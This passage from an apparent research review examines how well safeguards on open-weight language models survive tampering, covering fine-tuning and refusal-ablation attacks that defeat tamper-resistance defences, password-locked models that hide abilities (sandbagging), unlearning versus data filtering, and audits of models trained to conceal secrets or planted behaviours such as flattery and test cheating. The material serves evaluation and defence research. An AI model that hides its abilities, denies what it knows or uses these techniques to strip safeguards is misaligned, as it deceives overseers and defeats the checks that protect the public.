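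Both strategies assume an attacker who trains only for harmful behaviour. A real attacker also wants the model to stay useful, and can train for both goals at once. This changes the direction of each training step, which can get the attacker past the developer's defences. Zloczower and colleagues tried this on 16 models protected by six of the defences. The rate of harmful answers rose on all 16 models, by 20 to 74 percentage points. On 15 of them, average scores on four tests of general ability changed by between −2 and +7 points. The sixteenth gained 26 points, which suggests that its defence had reduced its general ability.

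The results were firmer for some of the 16 than for others. For one Qwen model the average rise was 24 points, but the standard deviation across three runs was 29, so at least one run must have achieved little. The six defences did not include TAR or SEAM, although Zloczower and colleagues argue that both have the same weakness. Their main results compare each model with itself before the attack, not with the same model after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the damage came from adapting the attack. For some defences, adapting it may have added little. Kuo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on Booster, one of the six, and got harmful answers to 72% of requests, compared with 77% for the undefended model.

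A second attack supports the broader explanation. It trained only for harmful behaviour but changed the pace of training, and it raised harmful answers by 64 to 71 points on the three models with one of the defences. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that these defences protect only the region around the path the developer expected an attacker to take. They recommend treating results against ordinary harmful fine-tuning as best-case rather than conservative estimates of a defence's strength.

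A failed fine-tuning attack is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning. On an ordinary model, the most likely explanation for the failure is that there was little to recover, but on a resistant model the resistance could also explain it. As an invented example, suppose half of the models of each kind contain a harmful ability that some prompt could reach, and fine-tuning never finds the ability in a model that lacks it. If fine-tuning misses the ability in 2% of the ordinary models that have it, an ordinary model in which fine-tuning finds nothing still has about a 2% chance of containing it. If fine-tuning misses it in 60% of the resistant models that have it, the chance for a resistant model is about 38%.

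ART measured the same problem with refusal ablation. Training the undefended model to withstand ablation lowered ablation's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 77% of requests, as it had before. An evaluator who used ablation to estimate the worst case would have underestimated how often attacks could succeed on the new model, even though ablation had been the stronger attack on the old one. Prompts could likewise exceed a limit set by fine-tuning if the developer had trained the model to withstand fine-tuning. To keep the estimate conservative, the evaluator needs to know which attacks the developer trained against and include held-out attacks of other kinds.

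## Does fine-tuning uncover an ability or teach it?

A model may score well after fine-tuning because its weights still held the ability or because the training supplied it. An attacker with a downloaded model benefits either way. But the difference matters to someone who uses fine-tuning to estimate what prompts could elicit, because prompts don't change the weights. On the rerouted model in the main experiment, tampering beat prompts by 0.38. If, say, 0.15 of that came from biology the model learned during the attack, better prompts could close at most the remaining 0.23.

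### Building a model with a known hidden ability

To build their password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two sources of answers, which they call the strong policy and the weak policy. For the strong policy in their coding task, they trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's solutions so that it would perform as well as it could. For the weak policy, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate the strong one, which it did badly, though after training it at least attempted each problem.

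They then collected both policies' answers to the same problems and combined them:

training set = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x, strong answer to x)}.

They trained a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on this set. Four-fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to respond only to the right one.

The score with the password is the ceiling. The researchers tried to reach it without the password by fine-tuning on problems they had kept out of the locking data. Because the password is part of a prompt, a prompt could have reached any score up to the ceiling. That answers the objection for these models, as long as the fine-tuning is too slight to teach the task from scratch.

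### What unlocked the models

The amount of training needed in the 2024 experiments depended mostly on the kind of answer.

| Task | Correct demonstrations needed | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one for most of the gain | Close to the ceiling |
| Mathematics problems | Often one for most of the gain | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining errors in code | Few | Clearly below the ceiling |
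| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred for most of the gain | Close to the ceiling |

One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so the coding result is hard to explain as new learning. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each one conveys so little information. A single example with the answer "C" is consistent both with answering correctly and with always choosing C.

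The shortfall on explaining errors came from the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train the strong policy for that task, and the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. When they instead used the strong policy's own explanations, which an evaluator would not have, the model came very close to the ceiling. On this task, the prompt with the password also beat fine-tuning, which counts against treating fine-tuning as an upper limit. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often left the locked models far below the ceiling no matter how many the researchers used. They note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

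Reinforcement learning worked less reliably. It needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark answers right or wrong. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt many problems, trained it on the best attempts, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak policy solved so few problems that there were few correct attempts to train on.

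Training on 512 demonstrations from a single domain usually raised scores in the other domains as much as training on all the domains did, although results varied on MMLU. This held even when each domain had its own password. Demonstrations in one domain contain few of the facts needed in another, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning uncovered existing abilities rather than teaching new ones.

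More surprisingly, fine-tuning on the weak policy's poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, which supports the same reading. The model could not have learned to do better from those answers, so merely disturbing the weights must have weakened the lock. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, which were locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not. This fits the earlier finding, because the domains Greenblatt and colleagues trained on were also locked, so the training had a lock to remove.

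But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models with no suppressed ability. A team asked to identify which of five models were locked misclassified three, even though it was allowed to use fine-tuning. A higher score after one demonstration is therefore good evidence that the ability was easy to elicit, but poor evidence that it had been suppressed, because the demonstration may only have shown the model what a good answer looks like.

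### How little training is enough

Without a password, researchers have to infer whether an ability was already there. They can, for example, measure how little training brings it back. In the main experiment, a single gradient step undid much of the unlearning.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. They then calculate

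excess description length = (sum of those losses over n examples) − n × (the finished model's average loss on new examples).

The result estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model gained from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 100 questions. The first model drops to 0.2 after five questions, so its excess loss is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits, so its excess loss is 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits. The second model gained ten times as much information, even though both started and ended with the same loss. The first probably had the ability already and only had to learn to use it on this task.

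Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, which they describe as conceptual illustrations. They warn that learning the required answer format causes a quick early improvement unrelated to ability, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A related approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about two sentences of text, so they can't hold much new knowledge. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, enough to store several pages of text, which makes it harder to rule out that training taught the model something new.

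Deeb and Roger object that tests of relearning speed lack a baseline. If a model recovers in 50 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model would take to learn the same facts from scratch. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this objection with a mathematical construction whose internal representation carries no information about the correct answers, yet one gradient step is enough to learn them. Fast recovery therefore can't prove that the knowledge was already there. In that construction, though, the attacker's training data supplies the answers, so a stricter test would use questions about facts the training data leaves out.

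### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed such a test. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, split the set into five groups of 157 questions, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. They choose facts for which knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of different historical events. If the score on the fifth group recovers, the retraining can't have supplied those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

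They define removal strictly. A method has removed a fact only if the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer to a question about that fact, Y, have zero mutual information (I(U(θ), Y) = 0), so the weights contain no information about the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should look no different on average.

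They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with knowledge from pre-training: dates of events, general MMLU questions, and WMDP hazardous-knowledge questions with overlapping items removed. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy in every case, on the scale described earlier that gives credit for guessing. Two of the methods, gradient difference and RMU, are among the eight in the main experiment. In a separate test, retraining also undid a third method from that experiment, RepNoise. For these methods, most of what fine-tuning brought back was probably still in the weights.

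As a control, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated birthdays of invented people. After retraining on some of these birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on the rest, little better than guessing. So retraining does not raise the score much when the model has no knowledge of the answers to uncover.

The control is less reassuring for WMDP, because a model can learn test-taking habits as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Retraining on some of those questions might teach a model to prefer long answers, raising its score on the rest even if the facts were unrelated. The dates are a better test here because all the options are years, and the knowledge came back on that test too.

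Deeb and Roger also tried to design a case in which their test would fail. They taught a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide only some of the birthdays. The hidden birthdays had to still be in the model, because the layers that had learned them did not change. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

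Even so, a failed recovery would not prove that the facts were gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. A successful recovery shows that the weights contain the facts, but not that any prompt could bring them out. Such a prompt exists for a password-locked model, but nobody knows whether one exists for an unlearned model.

### Models that never saw the material

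The clearest contrast comes from models that had no chance to learn the knowledge, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. Their stronger filter, which searched for terms associated with biological threats, removed about 8% of the documents. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text and protected some copies of it with representation rerouting.

They then fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The rerouted models' protection quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions did not change. All the models were trained on the same text, so it can't have taught the rerouted ones the answers. Che and colleagues used the same encyclopedia collection for their benign fine-tuning attack, so the gains from that attack probably didn't come from teaching either. Fine-tuning on biology papers, even harmless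 ones, is a less clean test, because the papers may explain concepts that help with the hazardous questions.

The filtered models also differed from the rerouted ones in how well they used information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models could read and reason about the subject but lacked the facts. The rerouted models tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer, which points to suppression. An evaluator with only black-box access could run this comparison, but it could be misleading, since a model trained to hide only what it remembers would also do well with the abstract.

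Teaching the filtered models the missing knowledge took far more training than undoing suppression. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, about 9,000 times the text used in the single-step attack on the unlearned Llama models. If teaching is this slow, short fine-tuning runs should mostly uncover abilities a model already has. The comparison is rough because the Llama models were more capable to begin with and may learn new biology faster.

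Enough fine-tuning can teach a model an ability it never had. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that process protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the protein families that the filter had removed from the pretraining data restored performance almost entirely, and larger models needed more computing power. Full recovery after long training on the missing material is therefore not evidence that a model had a hidden ability.

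Rosati and colleagues dispute how much the slow recovery of filtered models proves. Different sets of weights can give a network identical outputs, and the choice of weights affects how quickly fine-tuning works. They rewrote the models that O'Brien and colleagues released and trained each version for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
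|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. The held-out scores support that conclusion less well than the training scores do. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, and on new questions the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, down from about 15. The remaining gap is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. The runs were also much shorter than the original 10,000 steps. But the last row is hard to dismiss, because that model was trained on the biology text during pre-training and, after the rewriting, still scored slightly below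 the filtered model on new questions. An evaluator who judged only by its slow recovery would have concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give another reason to be careful when interpreting relearning speed. While pre-training a model on filtered text, they added steps that pushed it away from the unwanted medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with filtering alone already lacked the knowledge, so most of the extra text must have been needed because the other model had more difficulty learning. Slow recovery can mean that a model has little knowledge to uncover, that it learns the subject badly, or both.

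Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, might look like a large-scale example of a model that never saw the material. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. No outside group appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning closes that gap.

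Such a test would be less clean than the one on the filtered biology models. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares a base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. The base may therefore have seen much of what Moonshot later left out. The version that scored 90.5% would give a useful ceiling, as the password does for a password-locked model, but Moonshot would have to run that comparison itself or release the version. A model that still scores 81% also already shows most of the ability, which leaves only 9.5 points to recover.

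### Are planted locks too easy to undo?

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. A locked model can simply check for the password and answer accordingly. The researchers had also trained it specifically to do the task well, so its good answers may be easier to recover than those of a model that picked up the ability incidentally. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

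Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much the method of locking matters by training small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a few. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the ratio might be quite different for a large language model. More recent work tries to make the locks harder to remove. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* includes a model that combines a password lock with representation rerouting, on the assumption that changing the internal activations as well as the answers makes the ability harder to recover.

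Planted knowledge can also mislead in the opposite direction. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods largely resisted retraining, which recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Guessing alone would recover about 25% if the model had originally known nearly all the birthdays. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. That would make both locks and facts added by fine-tuning too easy to remove. The main experiment avoided both problems because the models had learned the biology in pre-training and the researchers suppressed it with methods that developers had proposed for real use.

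## Does the gap hold for other models, sizes and tasks?

The access gaps of 0.23 to 0.38 in the main experiment come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one multiple-choice biology test. Finding out whether they hold elsewhere would require running strong prompt attacks and strong tampering attacks on many models. The largest studies of open models ran only the tampering attacks. Their results can still give an upper limit on the access gap, because a plain request is itself a prompt. If a model scores 0.2 when asked plainly and 0.8 after tampering, the best prompt must score at least 0.2, so the gap for that tampering attack is at most 0.6.

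### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues applied their toolkit to eleven models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The table uses their biology results. For each model, it shows the highest product of accuracy and compliance that any method of removing safeguards achieved, minus the same product for the released model.

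| Model | WMDP-Bio accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
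| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. In this table, it widens up to 8 billion parameters for Llama and 32 billion for Qwen, but not beyond. The largest Llama's figure comes from fine-tuning alone, which puts it at a disadvantage, because the researchers could not make a good refusal-ablated version of it. If every Llama model gets the same fine-tuning on harmful examples, the gaps from smallest to largest are 0.32, 0.45, 0.53, 0.34 and 0.49 (the two 70B models), and 0.65. The gap then tends to rise with size, with a dip at 70 billion parameters, where the released models already complied with many requests.

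The trend follows partly from how the score works. Write a for accuracy and c for compliance, with 0 for the released model and 1 for the stripped one. Removing safeguards barely changes accuracy, so

safety gap = a₁c₁ − a₀c₀ ≈ a(c₁ − c₀).

Suppose that models of every size refused all dangerous requests when released and complied with all of them once their safeguards were removed. The gap would then equal each model's accuracy, so it would grow from 0.57 for the smallest Llama to 0.85 for the largest. It would grow because the larger model answers more biology questions correctly, not because its safeguards are easier to remove.

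In the real results, compliance changed as well. The gap doubled between the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, as accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.3 and the change in compliance grew by a factor of about 1.5. Compliance mattered even more for Qwen, where accuracy rose by only a fifth from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while the change in compliance rose from 0.17 to 0.80. Most of that increase came from the released models, which complied with 75% of dangerous requests at the smaller size and 20% at the larger. A wider safety gap can therefore mean that a developer's refusal training works better on ordinary requests. The smallest Qwen model had few refusals to remove, and every fine-tuning run lowered its compliance.

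The score also includes correct guesses, so a model that knew no biology but complied with everything would score about 0.25. Between the smallest and largest Llama, raw accuracy rises by half, but accuracy minus 0.25 nearly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.60. The raw product therefore understates how much the knowledge grew.

None of this shows that the access gap widens with model size, because the toolkit includes no jailbreaks. Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a refusal could not lower it. An attack could therefore change only compliance, so whether the gap grows with size depends on whether larger models resist jailbreaks better.

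The results also don't tell us how the gap for unlearned models changes with size, because these models had only been trained to refuse.

The safety gap varied somewhat by subject. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 405B model's gap was 0.65 for biology, 0.59 for chemistry and 0.51 for cybersecurity. Compliance was slightly higher for cybersecurity than for biology, so the smaller gap reflects the model's lower accuracy on cybersecurity questions. Fine-tuning away refusals also seems to reduce answer quality less in large models. On harmless trivia, the rated quality of answers fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1B model but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405B model.

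Harmless data could remove safeguards too. On the 8B Llama, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with safe answers, many of them refusals, raised compliance to 86%, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The harmless run was several times longer, so this doesn't show that harmless data is more effective per example.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

The benchmark from Hossain and colleagues covers more families and far more attacks. Its 21 main models come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have at most 8 billion parameters. Five are Llama models with added defences. They ran eight kinds of fine-tuning and one embedding-space attack on each of the 21, and the most harmful attack on every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

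Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which combines prompting with training, had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. It trains the model on harmful requests worded as a jailbreak that sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Its average score of 0.84 was only slightly above those of full fine-tuning (0.82) and LoRA (0.81), so someone with the weights could have done almost as well without the jailbreak wording.

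Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, had opposite effects in two model families. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, average harmfulness across malicious attacks was 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, and the worst cases were 0.85 and 0.89. Post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

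The two parts of a StrongREJECT score, compliance and answer quality, help explain the reversal. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen models refused harmful requests more often than those without post-training and also gave worse answers. Tampered Llama models refused about equally often with or without post-training, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers. Post-training therefore seems to have made Llama more useful to an attacker without making its refusals harder to remove. Two families and a handful of sizes are too few to show which pattern is more common.

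Base models are also a misleading starting point for measuring a gap, because a low score could easily be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 before any attack, and the post-trained version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues read samples of the output and attribute the difference mainly to the base model's failure to follow instructions.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models, with 30 tuning trials per attack instead of 40.

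| Model and attack | 8B version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, LoRA on harmful examples | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Qwen3, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |
| Llama 3 Instruct, LoRA on harmful examples | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |

The larger models were at least as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones, even with fewer trials. But the ceiling described earlier means that only small differences could appear.

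Defences didn't carry over well from one model family to another. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models with about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the Llama base model or on Qwen3. Booster did well only after the researchers tuned it, and only against a much weaker attack. It then cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but the Llama base model's score fell only to 0.41. Against full-strength LoRA, both defences failed on all three models, with scores of 0.82 or more. A developer who tested Booster on only one model with the weak attack could easily have concluded that it worked.

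The benchmark reports scores for tampering but not for jailbreak prompts, so it gives only an upper limit on the access gap. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 on plain requests and 0.90 under the most effective tampering attack, so its gap for the attacks tested is at most 0.26, and good jailbreaks could reduce it to zero. Other models refused more of the plain requests, which raises that limit but doesn't make a large gap more likely.

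### A score that can hide the effect of size

In contrast, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) reported in *TamperTest* that tamper resistance appeared uncorrelated with the number of parameters. They fine-tuned eleven models from four families on hazardous material for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334, higher than the versions with 0.6 billion (0.277) and 4 billion (0.284). A small Phi-3 model from Microsoft scored highest, at 0.358.

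Their score at each step is also a product:

score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × average accuracy on general tests.

They then take the area under this score over the whole attack, so a model that resists for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50. This is better than testing only at the end. But larger models are usually more accurate on both general tests and hazardous biology, which raises one factor in the score and lowers the other. Suppose a small model gets 0.5 on the general tests and 0.4 on WMDP-Bio, and a larger one gets 0.7 and 0.6. The small model scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the larger one 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, although nobody has tampered with either.

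The lack of a correlation may therefore be due more to the score than to the models. Most of the eleven models had no biology suppressed, so the attack had nothing to restore. Each test also used only 100 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and many of the published differences are too small to be reliable with that much error. The two studies' product scores could give opposite impressions of the same models. Accuracy and compliance are easier to interpret when a paper reports them separately.

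### Training for ability as well as compliance

An attacker with money and expertise might do more than remove refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the 120-billion-parameter version with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

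The study compared three versions of the model: a near-final copy of the released model, a copy trained to stop refusing, and copies each trained for ability in one field. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut refusals to almost zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, the model was also trained on expert questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, it was trained on 264 hacking exercises with a command line and a browser.

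In biology, the largest change was on a test of long written answers about making biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused, while the fine-tuned one passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues saw smaller gains on the other biology tests, where the model rarely refused. The model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

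The 0% doesn't measure how well prompting works on the released gpt-oss. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from rival open models that refused the same questions, but they left gpt-oss's score at zero. A jailbreak might have recovered much of the difference.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Anyone running gpt-oss can connect it to a browser without changing its weights, so part of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning comes from the browser. To measure the access gap fairly, evaluators would give the original and fine-tuned models the same browser and allow jailbreaks when prompting the original.

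On the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, the released model never refused. Training raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. No version of the model solved any of the harder simulated networks without hints, and neither did OpenAI's closed model o3. The trained model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Training on worked examples and choosing among several proposed actions at each step gained at most four percentage points.

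This is further evidence that fine-tuning is much better at removing suppression than at improving a model that isn't suppressed. It is stronger evidence than the similar result on the unmodified Llama model, because Wallace and colleagues put in far more effort. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so more of the same training may have had little to add. An older or less extensively trained model might gain more. The researchers also acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so they may not have reached the model's maximum performance.

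OpenAI had also removed some biology from gpt-oss's training data, cutting several datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found similar biology scores. The cuts seem to have kept very little biology knowledge from gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues used a more targeted filter and much smaller models, so the two results don't conflict.

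### Models that keep a secret

A hidden ability is only one thing an evaluator might look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. They built three kinds:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but won't say the word.
- The Secret Side Constraint model receives an encoded instruction along with each request, follows it, and won't reveal it.
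- The User Gender model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret, either from the conversation alone or from the conversation and the output of an elicitation tool.

The two most effective prompting tools were prefilling and user persona sampling. User persona sampling has the model continue the user's message instead of its own, on the theory that the model learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

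Most of the internal tools read activations without changing them. The logit lens converts the activations from a middle layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. Another tool compares those activations with the numbers that represent each word. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept.

The table gives the auditor's scores when the model received direct demands for the secret and when it received ordinary requests. For Taboo and User Gender, the score is a success rate in percent. For the encoded instruction, it rates how close the best of five guesses came, on a 100-point scale.

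| Model | Direct: no tool | Direct: best prompting tool | Direct: best internal tool | Ordinary: no tool | Ordinary: best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| Secret Side Constraint | 13.4 | 96.8 | 52.2 | 23.7 | 48.8 |
| User Gender | 50.5 | 97.7 | 87.0 | 51.8 | 85.4 |

Prompting clearly worked better than the internal tools for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the internal tools did better on Taboo, but this depends on the ordinary requests, where the auditor had the hints and no prompting tool. On direct demands, user persona sampling did slightly better than any internal tool, though all of these methods did badly. Training had suppressed the secret English word so strongly that the model avoided it even when continuing a message somebody else had started. Asking for the word in another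 language improved the results.

The internal tools are particularly weak when a prompt directly demands the secret. A model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at all. But the Taboo model has to use its secret word to give a hint, so the tools have something to find.

These results show that reading a model's internals can reveal less than a good prompt does. They don't measure the access gap as the main experiment did, because the only attack that changed activations, adding random noise, barely helped, and nobody fine-tuned the models to reveal their secrets. We therefore don't know what changing the weights would have achieved. Some of the attacks labelled "black-box" also need more access than many chat services give, because the user has to write the start of the model's reply or ask the model to finish the user's message, both of which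 are always possible for someone running an open model.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Several groups extended this kind of comparison in 2026 to models with planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

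| Tool given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user persona sampling, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

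Prompting tools performed best, but only when a second model generated a wide range of inputs for them. Without those inputs, they were no better than ordinary chat. For one tool, the difference between these two setups was larger than the usual benefit of white-box access. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Internal tools did help on the easiest group of models. These had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers. Five internal tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a second model reached 86.6%. When the researchers also penalised confessions during training, the internal tools made the agent about 4 percentage points worse. Steering towards honesty failed partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not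 have, and the agent wasted time following up these false confessions.

An internal tool may perform poorly because of how the agent used it. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A more capable investigator might get more from the same readings and also need less help to write good prompts.

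In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a white-box tool reveals from what a better question would have revealed. They trained 720 copies of a model with 2 billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules with one to four conditions. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest.

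Asking the model for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanation was true. When it was false or missing, gradient-based tools, which measure how much each part of the input affects the decision, improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these three methods' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the input, not which facts the rule used.

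They also derived a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For an ideal predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the other three are known, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool adds nothing new, an ideal predictor gains nothing from it. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. A real agent isn't ideal, so a tool might help it just by drawing attention to something it could have worked out from the conversation. Any comparison that gives the prompting side a weak investigator is open to that objection.

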